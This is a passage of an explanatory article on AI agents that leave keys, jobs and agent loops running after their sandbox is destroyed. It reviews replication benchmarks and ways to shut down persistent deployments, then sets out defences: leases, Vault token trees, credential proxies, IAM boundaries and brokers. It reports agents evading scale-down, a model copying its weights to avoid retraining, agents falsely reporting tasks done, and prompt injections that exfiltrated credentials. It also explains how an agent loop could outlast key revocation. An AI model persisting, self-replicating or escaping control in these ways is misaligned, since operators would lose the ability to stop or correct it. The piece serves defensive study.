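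The 60-day figure probably overstates the problem, because some agents run only once a quarter. The 180-day figure is better evidence, since an agent on a quarterly schedule should have run at least once in that time. Both figures describe one vendor's customers, who may not be typical, and a security vendor benefits when forgotten agents look dangerous. The survey also counts agents that companies had set up, not keys or jobs that agents created, so it can't be used to estimate how often a sandboxed agent leaves something behind.

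The forgotten Tuesday check had no owner, and Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, described the same problem to Pogorelec. When a company stops using an agent, he said, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". In the survey, 19% of agents had keys or tokens in their configuration that never expired.

About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the company, through a webhook that didn't verify who sent the request. Someone who starts one of these agents doesn't need its credentials, because the agent still has them and uses them when it runs.

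## What leftovers add to containment and self-replication threats

An operator whose agent misbehaves can destroy the sandbox or stop the model run. Both remedies work only if they end the agent's influence, which means that nothing the agent set up keeps acting and no model keeps deciding what to do next. The nightly report job keeps acting after the agent has gone, but it runs fixed code without a model making decisions. An agent loop on a rented server would also keep acting, with a model still deciding what to do.

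Many leftovers, such as an access key whose only copy was in the sandbox, don't break the assumption. Others, like the notes OpenAI's agents left on a package server, have an effect only if someone finds them.

Stopping the model run usually means ending one session. The model keeps serving other customers, and a loop that calls it from another machine with its own key may look like another customer. Even if the provider withdrew the model from everyone, the nightly job would still run.

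### From an idle key to a copied model

Leftovers differ in what they need to keep working and in who can take that away. The last row of the table covers a model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and a suitable machine can run the model.

| What is left | What it needs | Can it adapt or spread? | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An idle resource, such as an unused key or account | The provider's record, and sometimes a fee | No, but a person or another agent may use it | The account's owner or the provider |
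| Fixed code that keeps acting, such as the nightly job | A little computing time and a role or key | It can't adapt, and spreads only if its code already does so | The account's owner or the provider |
| An agent loop that calls a hosted model | A small machine, a model API key and a way to pay for calls | Both, within its permissions and the model's abilities | The machine's host, the model provider, the key's owner or whoever pays |
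| Model weights on acquired compute | The weights, a machine that can run them, and money or someone else's hardware | Both, within the model's abilities | Whoever controls the machine or its network connection |

If someone renames the database table that holds the sales figures, the fixed code fails every night until an engineer repairs it. An agent loop with the same job could read the error message, look for the new table and rewrite its query. It might also recreate a deleted schedule, if it still had permission. An operator can remove the parts of fixed code in any order, but an agent loop may repair one part while the operator is removing another.

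A loop also needs the right permissions to spread. With an administrator's key, it can order a second machine and start a copy of itself there, but read-only access to sales data isn't enough for that.

An agent can also keep running inside the company that built it. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview treats "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment" as separate pathways to harm. In an internal deployment, the agent doesn't have to copy its weights outside the company. The company unknowingly supplies the machine, the model and the money, and can cut off all three once it finds out.

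### Why an agent loop needs no stolen weights

Much of the worry about self-replication has concerned model weights, which are hard to copy because the files are large and companies guard the weights of their closed models. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 Alignment Forum post, points out that an agent can copy itself without them. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. A few text files, about 50 KB in total, define what makes a particular OpenClaw agent distinctive. The program is free to download, and the agent relies on a hosted model for its reasoning.

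In the post's example, Alice tells her agent to make a copy of itself on the cloud service DigitalOcean. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to order a server, installs OpenClaw, copies its text files across and starts the new agent. Alice asked for the copy and nothing was stolen, but if she later forgets about it, it becomes a leftover that can make decisions.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used an openly available model whose weights take up about 119 GB, more than two million times as much as the text files. Uploading the weights over a home connection at 10 megabits a second would take about 26 hours, while the text files would take a fraction of a second. But over a 10-gigabit link between data centres, the weights would take less than two minutes, so size alone is a weak barrier there.

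A leftover loop and a self-hosted model differ less in running cost than in file size. A loop that makes a five-cent model call every ten minutes costs $216 over 30 days, plus about $36 for one vCPU at the price E2B has listed. Air and colleagues put the rent for hardware to run their 119 GB model at $5 to $8 an hour, or $3,600 to $5,760 over 30 days. Their smaller models ran on a single GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, or $720 to $1,440. A loop that constantly calls an expensive model could cost more than any of these.

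The provider of the hosted model can also cut off the loop's access without knowing where the server is, because it receives the text of every request and can block the key. The server would keep running, but the loop would get only error messages and couldn't decide how to respond to them. Blocking the key wouldn't disable a copy of the weights running on a rented machine, because that copy doesn't depend on the provider.

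This control weakens if the loop has alternatives. *Personality self-replicators* notes that an agent can switch to another model or provider, and may be able to disguise its requests. Its dependence on several services can be written as:

$$t_{\text{stop}} = \min_{n \in N}\ \max_{a \in A_n} t_a$$

Here $N$ is the set of things the loop needs, such as a model, a machine and money. $A_n$ is the set of alternatives it has for need $n$, and $t_a$ is the time when alternative $a$ stops working. The loop fails when it runs out of alternatives for any one need. Suppose its only machine lasts until day 30 and its three model keys stop working on days 5, 12 and 20. The loop would stop on day 5 if it had only the first key, but it lasts until day 20 if it has all three and can switch between them.

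By the same reasoning, the number of copies is a poor measure of how hard a deployment would be to shut down. Ten agents that share one model key all stop when the provider blocks it, but ten agents with separate keys, hosts and payers need ten separate interventions.

Openly available models make the last two rows of the table harder to tell apart. A loop that loses access to a hosted model could rent a GPU and run an open model with the same text files. The model would be different, but the loop could continue the same task. As open models improve, blocking a key will be less effective at stopping the loop.

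### What replication tests have measured

In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the skills an agent would need to replicate across the internet. AISI broke replication down into requirements small enough to test, which gave it four domains and 20 families of tasks. Its announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another. AISI ran seven models and published domain results for the best five.

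| Domain | An example task | How the models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for an AWS account, with simulated email and text-message checks | Good at ordering machines and handling cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check completely |
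| Replicating onto compute | Deploy a copy that can itself deploy another copy | Struggled |
| Persistence | Set up a control system for a network of machines | Struggled to build robust, lasting deployments |

The best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of them in their hardest versions. Some failures had little to do with skill, since models sometimes reported tasks as done without attempting them, or refused after identifying the environment as simulated.

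AISI meant the results to be used only as evidence that a model can't replicate, which is probably true of a model that can't do all the component tasks, because a model that can do them might still fail to combine them. Failure on a task is less reassuring when the concern is leftovers. An agent loop that calls a hosted model doesn't need to extract weights. An agent that already holds its user's cloud credentials has no identity check to pass, and it can request a controller from AWS instead of building a lasting deployment from scratch.

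AISI's definition of persistence includes escaping human control for long periods. A controller in the user's own account doesn't meet that condition, because the user can find and delete it. A model could therefore do badly on the persistence tasks and still leave something running for a year if nobody looked for it.

In its December 2025 trends report, AISI tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models remained best at obtaining money and compute and weakest at deploying copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI judged that these models, which are now well over a year old, were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent has to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing.

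*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests persistence more directly. It gave eight models five tasks in Docker containers: copying a file, starting a process, keeping a process running in the background, scheduling a relaunch, and copying a program to a neighbouring container. The models completed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations, and three models passed all five tasks.

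Unlike the nightly report, SOCK's scheduling task has the agent set up a schedule inside its container, so destroying the container would normally remove it. The agent can also pass by scheduling a harmless script instead of itself. Raizada and colleagues left buying compute out of the benchmark because it was too complex to simulate. The results therefore show that models could use ordinary scheduling tools in 2025, which is enough to leave fixed code running somewhere but far from enough to sustain an independent agent.

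In more recent tests that combined these steps, Air and colleagues found that several models could break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies of an open model there. Some of those copies went on to do the same. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in Anthropic's simplified evaluations. The evaluations left out some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

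Zhou and Freeman were mainly interested in small models, which can run on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. A 9-billion-parameter model ran on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. This extrapolation covers only simplified tests, and matching GLM-5.2's score on them wouldn't show that a small model could spread in the wild.

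Replication also matters less in companies' safety policies than it used to. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it as a capability that triggers stricter safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't delay releases. The companies therefore have less reason to publish a replication score with each new model, even though existing tests show rapid progress.

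### Capability and inclination

These scores don't measure whether a model would try to replicate without being asked, because Air and colleagues instructed agents to copy a model and SOCK instructed them to schedule a relaunch. A model might be able to do both without ever having a reason to.

Some tests have examined why an agent might replicate itself. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) had agents manage their own service on a Kubernetes cluster while an outside process kept reducing the number of running copies. In one recorded run, the agent first raised the number again. When that failed, it created a new Deployment with the same software and settings, which the outside process could not reach. Other agents kept raising the number in the original Deployment, to no effect. The paper reports that more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under pressures of this kind.

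Self-preservation is hard to distinguish from diligence in such a test. In the updated version in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the agent must keep its service available without interruption. A human engineer with those instructions might also create a second Deployment. The test separately records how often agents go beyond three copies, which is better evidence of a problem because the task may not need that many. Even an agent that is only trying to keep a service up can leave a controller running that nobody remembers.

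Other experiments produced attempts under special conditions. In one cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. These results suggest that whether models make such attempts depends heavily on the situation, and that in 2025 they rarely did so without a prompt.

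People disagree about what the incidents of July 2026 show. The agents were trying to get better test scores. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Vishal Misra, who said that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed lax sandboxes. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, agrees that the agents were trying to cheat a test. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will look harder for gaps.

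These positions differ less than they seem to, because an agent that is only trying to raise its test score can still leave working credentials behind. Anthropic responded to the incidents by modestly raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models, from very low to low, in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It cited greater uncertainty as the reason.

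A person can also supply the inclination to self-replicate by writing that goal into an agent's text files. *Personality self-replicators* mentions a developer with a project like this. Selection could then shape the agents, whatever the original author intended. Agents that copy themselves often would become more common than agents that don't, and changes to their text files would pass to the copies. This argument requires a population that survives for many generations, and no such population is known. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts breaking into systems and breaking out of sandboxes as things agents have already done, but describes full escape as still hypothetical.

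### Could anyone shut down a persistent deployment?

An agent loop depends on companies that can refuse to serve it, and optimists think this will be enough to contain it. The most direct evidence for their view is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines what the agents could do, what they might try to do and how closely the companies watched them. The report concludes that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it highly robust.

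METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR had unusually good access, though companies could redact information and could have left the exercise without anyone disclosing it. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months, so the finding may already be out of date.

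Both of METR's conditions matter for leftovers. An active investigation starts only after someone suspects something, and a forgotten job raises no suspicion. OpenAI's staff overlooked two administrator accounts for nearly nine days, even while investigating the run that had created them. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That figure covers all kinds of intrusions, most of which presumably involved no AI agents.

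Leaving a process running for ten days matters much more if it spreads. A nightly report job would still be one job after ten days. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. In ten days, one copy would become 32 if it doubled every two days, or four if it doubled every five.

Billing is the check common to all paid services. It exposed the DN42 agent's machines, but a small loop would probably go unnoticed. Some hosting companies also offer free machines, which are powerful enough for a loop because the model runs elsewhere. *Personality self-replicators* argues that an agent would eventually need to raise money, and reports that some experiments with self-funding agents have succeeded, though hype makes the claims hard to judge. A bank can cut off a card fairly easily, but according to the post, it is less clear how anyone would shut down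 a cryptocurrency token.

Identity checks looked like a strong barrier in 2025, when every model failed the one in RepliBench. AISI expected this to change because better image generators had come out after its tests. More importantly, the checks apply when someone opens an account. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents deployed their proxy apps under other people's accounts, so a check on new customers would not have stopped them. An agent working in its user's account benefits from the check the user already passed.

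A provider can shut down only what it has noticed, and a server that runs an agent loop is hard to notice because it looks much like any other web app that calls a language model. Thousands of companies run those. *Personality self-replicators* recommends that hosting companies learn to detect servers that call model providers frequently, and that model providers learn to recognise the agents' requests, though it acknowledges that separating unacceptable agents from legitimate ones may be very difficult. Even so, the host can see the server's traffic and who pays for it, while the model provider can see what the agent is trying to do.

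Large-scale computing is much easier to notice. Copying a big model involves a long transfer, and running it keeps GPUs busy. Few servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers an agent could get into is probably the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory. Inside an AI company, these signs stand out less because staff move large models and start GPU jobs every day.

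The evidence for shutdown is therefore strongest for large deployments on a few companies' machines and weakest for small ones that nobody has reason to check. This also makes the most alarming forecasts hard to assess. Ortutay reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. A swarm that large would be easy to notice, and every test described above involved far fewer machines.

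Household devices would be the hardest place to clean up. They have no cloud bill and no administrator, and a replicator that carried its own weights would have no model key to block. Such a clean-up can take a long time even without an AI model. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of the computer virus Emotet and arrested people involved, but it was spreading again within a year.

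## Tying what an agent creates to the life of its run

The nightly report job outlives its sandbox because nothing in AWS's records links the two. An operator can add a link before the run starts, so that whatever the agent creates stops working after teardown unless someone decides to keep it. The most general way to do this comes from 1980s research on file servers.

### Leases

*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way for workstations to keep local copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated copy. Before changing a file, the server had to get approval from each workstation that held a copy. Without a time limit, a workstation that crashed and never responded would have blocked all changes to the file. Gray and Cheriton therefore made each workstation's right to approve changes expire after about 10 seconds unless the workstation renewed it. If a workstation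 crashed, the server waited out the remaining seconds and then changed the file, without having to contact the workstation or establish that it had crashed.

The same property is useful after teardown, when there is no agent left to ask. The operator's orchestrator, the program that starts and stops runs, can attach a 10-minute lease to everything the agent creates and renew it until teardown. A separate program, the sweep, checks every 5 minutes for lapsed leases and deletes the objects they belong to.

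The last renewal happens no later than teardown, so the lease lapses at most 10 minutes afterwards. The next sweep comes at most 5 minutes after that. With a lease term $T$ and a sweep interval $S$, the excess lifetime is

$$L \le T + S = 10 + 5 = 15 \text{ minutes}$$

If the platform destroys the sandbox at 14:30, right after a renewal, the lease expires at 14:40. A sweep that ran just before 14:40 would leave the object in place, and the next sweep would delete it just before 14:45.

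The limit holds only if the sweep works and the object can be deleted. Each failed sweep adds 5 minutes, so three failures in a row raise the limit to 30 minutes. A sweep without permission to delete schedules will never remove one. A credential that expires by itself doesn't need the sweep, so its limit is 10 minutes.

The orchestrator should renew the leases, because if the agent can renew its own, an agent loop left running on another machine can keep them from ever lapsing. Each run also needs a latest end time that no renewal can extend. Gray and Cheriton noted that a workstation that renews in advance keeps renewing leases on files nobody is using, and an orchestrator would do the same for a sandbox that nobody remembered to destroy, like TanStack's unswept runs.

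Short leases require more renewals, but the extra traffic is usually small. Gray and Cheriton estimated that total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher with a 10-second lease than with one that never expired. The greater risk for an agent operator is that the orchestrator crashes for more than 10 minutes, because the sweep would then delete the work of runs that are still going. The sweep would also delete things early if its clock were fast and late if its clock were slow, so the lease has to be long compared with any likely clock error.

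### Token trees

Leases need something to keep track of them, such as HashiCorp's Vault, a server that stores secrets and issues them to programs. A program presents a Vault token to get other secrets, and it can use that token to create more tokens. According to HashiCorp's *Tokens*, each new token normally becomes a child of the one that created it, and revoking a token also revokes all its descendants. This stops anyone from escaping revocation by creating new tokens.

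A child can't outlive its parent, whatever its own expiry time. HashiCorp gives the example of a token with two hours left whose child has three hours. Vault revokes both after two. In general, a token $d$ with parent $p$ ends at

$$t_{\text{end}}(d) = \min\bigl(t_{\text{expiry}}(d),\ t_{\text{end}}(p)\bigr)$$

A GitHub app's one-hour token, by contrast, can create a deploy key that never expires.

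An orphan token in Vault has no parent, so revoking the token used to create it doesn't affect it. Users with the right permissions can create orphans deliberately, and some preconfigured roles issue them. Logging in through another method, such as a GitHub account, also produces an orphan. An agent that holds login details can therefore start a new tree of tokens that the operator's revocation won't affect. It is safer for the orchestrator to log in and give the agent only a child token. Operators also have to choose the right command, because one of Vault's revocation commands removes the parent and turns its immediate children into orphans.

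Vault can issue a simpler kind of token, called a batch token, that can't create child tokens or be renewed. For service tokens, the ordinary kind, an administrator can set a maximum lifetime that renewal can't extend, which would serve as the run's latest end time. Vault also returns a reference, called an accessor, with each service token. An orchestrator can store the accessor with the run's ID and use it to revoke the token when the run ends, without keeping a copy of the token. HashiCorp gives the job scheduler Nomad as an example of a service that can work this way.

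The tree extends to some credentials outside Vault. When a program asks for an AWS key, Vault can create a new AWS user with its own key and attach a lease to it. When the lease ends, Vault deletes the user, according to HashiCorp's *AWS secrets engine*. Revoking the agent's Vault token ends every lease obtained with it, and HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* says that AWS keys are deleted as soon as their lease is revoked. If the agent in the example had got its key this way, the key would have ended with the run, but the schedule would have remained because AWS created it and Vault has no record of it.

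Vault's leases are short only if someone configures them to be. The sample AWS key in HashiCorp's documentation has a lease of 768 hours, or 32 days. Fixed secrets that an administrator has stored in Vault have no lease, so an agent that reads one can keep using its copy until someone changes the secret at its source.

Revocation can also fail. According to HashiCorp, if Vault can't reach the system that holds a credential, it stops trying after six attempts and marks the lease as irrevocable. HashiCorp's *How to list and revoke Vault irrevocable leases by Vault lease id* includes a sample in which a network fault has left a five-minute database credential in this state. An administrator can force Vault to drop the lease, but HashiCorp warns that this removes Vault's record of it even if the credential still works.

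A program can't delete an AWS user until it has removed everything attached to that user, including keys, certificates and any password, according to AWS's *DeleteUser*. HashiCorp's sample permissions for Vault cover keys, policies and group memberships but not passwords, so Vault would probably fail to delete a user if someone had given that user a password.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-15* (2021) disclosed a bug in Vault that could leave a lease with no expiry if it was renewed just before it expired. HashiCorp fixed the bug and published a script for finding affected secrets. Operators who rely on leases should still check occasionally that credentials stop working when their leases end.

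### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

A lease limits how long a copied secret works, while a proxy can prevent the secret from being copied at all. In February 2026, Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a malicious prompt. Along with routine steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's AWS credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 repeat runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. The prompt would have failed if the credentials had been somewhere the agent couldn't read.

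Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds credentials to the agent's requests:

1. The agent sends a request with no credential, or with a meaningless placeholder.
2. The proxy checks the destination against a list of permitted ones.
3. It looks up the credential for that destination and adds it to the request.
4. It logs the request and forwards it.

The agent receives the reply without ever holding the credential. Docker's *Credentials* describes this arrangement for Docker sandboxes, and Cloudflare has built it into its sandbox product.

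The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request to change it. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes how each sandbox gets its own temporary certificate authority, which lets the proxy read the traffic and encrypt it again. AWS requests are harder to handle than most because each one has to be signed with the secret, so the proxy must produce the signature instead of just inserting a password. Anthropic warns that some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly, so the network must also block any route around the proxy.

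The proxy can filter requests as well as add credentials. In Cloudflare's examples, it allows only requests that read data, uses a different credential for each sandbox, or allows access to two code-hosting sites only while the agent installs its software.

If a proxy holds the operator's key outside the sandbox and signs the agent's requests, the agent has no copy of the key to leave behind after teardown. But a permitted request can still create something that lasts. If the proxy allows requests to AWS's scheduler, the agent can schedule a nightly job that runs under its own execution role without using the proxy. A request for a new access key is worse, because AWS returns the new secret in its reply, which the proxy then passes into the sandbox. To prevent this, the proxy has to recognise and refuse such requests, or remove secrets from the replies.

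A scheduled job stays under the proxy's control only if its later runs also go through the proxy. When Claude works in Slack, Anthropic sends scheduled requests along the same path as typed ones, through a sandbox and then a proxy. Removing the credential from that proxy would cut off the scheduled runs too, but it would not affect a job on AWS Lambda that runs without going through the proxy.

### Limiting what an agent may create

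An operator can also have the provider refuse certain requests, whichever route they take. On AWS, a permissions boundary sets the most that a user or role can do, so an action has to be in both the permissions and the boundary. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user named Shirley, whose boundary covers three services. An administrator gives her permission to create users, but her attempt to create one fails because the boundary doesn't include that action.

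Permissions boundaries are useful for agents because an administrator can require them on new users and roles. In AWS's example, an employee named Zhang may create users only with a particular boundary attached. When Zhang forgets to attach it, AWS refuses the request. An agent under the same rule could still create a role for a job, but a person would have set the role's limits in advance.

This narrows what an agent can bring about through jobs. If every role that agent $a$ may pass to a job has the boundary $B$, then in the earlier notation

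$$E(a) \subseteq P(a) \cup B$$

The policy below shows how an operator might apply these limits to an agent's role. It contains only denials, so the agent needs a separate policy that grants the permissions for its task.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:CreateUser", "iam:CreateAccessKey"],
      "Resource": "*" },

    { "Effect": "Deny",
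      "Action": "iam:CreateRole",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": { "StringNotEquals": { "iam:PermissionsBoundary":
        "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:policy/AgentBoundary" } } },

    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["iam:PutRolePermissionsBoundary",
                 "iam:DeleteRolePermissionsBoundary",
                 "iam:CreatePolicyVersion",
                 "iam:SetDefaultPolicyVersion"],
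      "Resource": "*" },

    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "iam:PassRole",
      "NotResource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-jobs/*" },

    { "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["scheduler:CreateSchedule", "events:PutRule"],
      "Resource": "*" }
  ]
}
```

"Version" identifies the version of AWS's policy language by date, and "Statement" contains the list of rules. In each rule, "Effect" is the outcome, "Action" lists the requests the rule covers, and "Resource" lists the objects, where an asterisk means all of them. A denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere.

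- The first rule stops the agent from creating users and access keys.
- The second refuses any new role unless the request attaches the boundary called AgentBoundary. The long string is the boundary's full name, including a made-up account number.
- The third stops the agent from changing or removing a role's boundary, or rewriting the policy that defines it.
- The fourth uses "NotResource", which means everything except the objects listed. The agent can attach only roles in the agent-jobs group to its jobs.
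- The last blocks new schedules and event rules.

The last rule would also have blocked the nightly report that the developer asked for. An operator could drop the rule, or keep it and have another program create approved schedules.

A deny list can easily be incomplete, because providers offer many ways to start a job. This policy, for example, doesn't stop an agent from connecting a function to a queue. A narrow boundary that allows only a few named services is safer. The sample in AWS's *Creating a permissions boundary* requires a boundary on new roles but still allows every action in Lambda and in the service that manages event rules. AWS labels that part overly permissive. An agent with those permissions could set up a lasting job, and the boundary would limit what the job could do but not how long it ran.

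Boundaries don't block every way to get a permission. Some AWS objects, such as stored secrets, have their own policies on who may use them. If such a policy directly names a user in the same account, that user gets access even when the boundary doesn't mention the service. Only an explicit denial in the boundary prevents this.

A service control policy, or SCP, applies such limits to an entire AWS account in an organisation. AWS allows a request only if the SCP, the boundary and the user's own permissions all allow it. Because an SCP limits every request in the account, it also restricts existing leftovers. An operator who suspects that an unknown key is in use can deny the dangerous actions across the account before finding the key. But the denial applies equally to people, so an SCP that blocks all new schedules will also stop engineers who share the account with agents from creating them.

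### A separate account for each run

That conflict disappears if agents have their own accounts. *How to Run Claude Code and Cursor Agents Against Real Infrastructure* (Philogene, 2026) recommends giving agents a dedicated cloud account or project, where the platform creates a fresh environment for each task and destroys it when the task ends. Philogene runs Qovery, which sells such environments, but the pattern doesn't depend on its product. A stricter version gives each run its own account and closes the account when the run ends.

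A separate cloud account for each run works something like a container's membership list. The account would hold only the key, the schedule, the function and the roles, so the operator wouldn't have to work out which objects the agent had made. Closing it would cover forgotten objects as well as known ones.

However, closing an account is slower than destroying a container. AWS has long kept closed accounts recoverable for 90 days, and Google Cloud has kept deleted projects for 30. If someone reopens an account within that time, anything left in it may come back too, so it is safer to revoke the credentials and delete the resources first, and to treat closure as a backstop. Philogene suggests testing whether the operator can invalidate all of an agent's credentials in under a minute, a test that an operator relying on account closure alone might fail.

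The agent's account also has to be truly separate from the company's other accounts. The report needs sales data from the company's main account, so an administrator has to let the agent's account read it. Anything the agent creates in the main account through that permission will remain after its own account closes. Philogene avoids the problem by giving agents synthetic or masked data, which works for testing software but not for reporting actual sales. Shared services can also undo the separation, as OpenAI's package server did.

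### Run limits and brokers

Cloud services that run code on request limit the length of each run, as supercomputer centres do. Lambda's limit is 15 minutes. The provider enforces the limit, so it works even if the orchestrator has crashed and the operator has forgotten the job.

A time limit on a run doesn't stop whatever starts the next one. A nightly Lambda job can continue for years without any run coming close to Lambda's limit. A limit on each machine has the same weakness when a controller manages the machines, because the controller will replace any that time out. To stop new runs or replacement machines from starting indefinitely, an operator has to put an end date on the schedule or the controller.

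A broker can require that date. It is a program that orders resources for the agent and holds the only credential that can do so. Xie and colleagues describe a supercomputer system that works this way. An AI model may draft the request for a job, but fixed rules check it, and a scheduler that doesn't use a model chooses the machine. The confidence and reasons stated in the draft can't override the rules. The system records each decision and why it rejected other options, and it never puts credentials in the model's prompt.

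An operator could also have a cloud broker refuse any resource that lacks a named owner or an end date. If the agent requests a nightly 2 a.m. schedule without either, the broker returns an error saying both are missing. The agent tries again with the developer's name and a date three months ahead. The broker looks up the name in the staff directory, checks that three months is within the limit for schedules, and creates the schedule with that end date. It also records the run's ID, which AWS's request has no field for.

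The broker should check the owner's name because an agent that needs one to get its request accepted will supply one, possibly the wrong one. It should ask the named person to confirm, at least for anything that will outlast the run. It also has to set an end date that the provider enforces, where the provider supports one. Machines usually have no end-date setting, so the broker has to delete them itself, and it can't do that if it is down. An agent with any other credential for the account can order resources without the broker.

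| Safeguard | Keys and tokens | Scheduled jobs and triggers | Running services | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease with a sweep | Yes | Yes, if registered | Yes, if registered | A failed sweep or an object it can't delete |
| Vault token tree | Yes, if Vault issued them | No | No | Orphan tokens and failed revocations |
| Credential-adding proxy | Stops copying of existing secrets | Only if it blocks the request | Only if it blocks the request | Permitted requests can create lasting objects |
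| Boundaries and denials | Can block new ones | Can block them or limit their power | Can block them or limit their power | No effect on how long a permitted object lasts |
| Account for each run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Closure delays, and access to other accounts |
| Provider's run limit | No | Limits each run only | Yes, unless a controller replaces them | No effect on whatever starts the next run |
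| Broker | Yes, if ordered through it | Yes, if ordered through it | Yes, if ordered through it | Any credential that bypasses it |

These safeguards work better together. For example, a per-run account makes strict denials tolerable, and a proxy can hold the broker's credential so that the agent can order things only through the proxy. For a small team, the easiest useful start is probably a temporary credential that can't create keys and a rule that every schedule needs an end date.

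### Handing a job over to an owner

One objection is that many agents are useful because they leave things running. The developer wanted a report every night, and a safeguard that deleted the job 15 minutes after teardown would have stopped the reports. Operators will turn clean-up off if it keeps breaking requested work.

The supercomputer system of Xie and colleagues suggests an answer. A permanent service takes charge of each job, monitors it and retries it within set limits, so something with a longer life than the agent is responsible for the job from the start. A requested cloud job could move to a person in the same way before teardown:

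1. The orchestrator lists what the run has created and is still working.
2. The agent proposes which items to keep and gives a reason for each.
3. A named person accepts or rejects each item.
4. The orchestrator moves accepted items out of the run's account or lease, and gives each an execution role that the owner has approved.
5. Each item gets a date by which the owner must renew it.
6. The orchestrator lets everything else lapse, including the credentials the agent used to build the accepted items.

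For the nightly report, the developer would accept the schedule, the function and their roles. The access key the agent made for testing would expire when the run ends. A lack of response should count as a rejection, because otherwise a busy developer would end up owning everything the agent created.

AWS similarly separates temporary from lasting access for software companies that set up products in their customers' accounts. Its *Understanding permissions* describes a company that needs broad temporary permissions once, to create machines, storage and a role. The role remains, but its boundary limits it to the daily work of starting and stopping machines and handling the data. The company can't alter the boundary after AWS has approved it, so later changes to the role's permissions can't exceed what AWS reviewed. Access for an agent's set-up work could be divided the same way.

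Handover depends on people paying attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. A developer who has to accept 30 items after every session will soon accept them all without reading them. An operator can keep the list short by letting test keys and temporary machines expire without asking the developer.

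The renewal date keeps the Tuesday check that nobody inherited from running indefinitely. With a 90-day term, the check would run for at most 90 days after its last renewal. If the owner leaves the company, the renewal request goes unanswered and the job stops. Some useful jobs will also stop because their owner was on holiday. Early reminders make this less likely, and disabling a job for a few weeks before deleting it makes the mistake easy to reverse. If a job's failure would do real harm, a team is a better owner than one person.

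### Accounts and services at other companies

All of these safeguards require the operator to control a system such as the cloud account, the secrets manager or the network. If an agent opens an account with another company, the operator doesn't control that account. Vault didn't issue its password, an AWS boundary doesn't apply to it, and it stays open when the run's own account closes. The agent can sign up on a web page, so the broker never receives a request for it.

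The proxy comes closest to covering this case, because the sign-up request has to leave the sandbox. If the proxy permits only a few named sites, the agent can't register with a tunnelling service the way GPT-5.6 Sol did in the UK test. But agents need some outside sites for ordinary work, and many of those sites let anyone store files or run programs.

Anthropic encountered this problem in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. The agent's virtual machine could connect to Anthropic's API, which it needed to function. A security researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents there with a key from someone else's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on its list of permitted sites. Anthropic concluded that permitting a site is a "capability grant", because it permits everything the site can do for any account.

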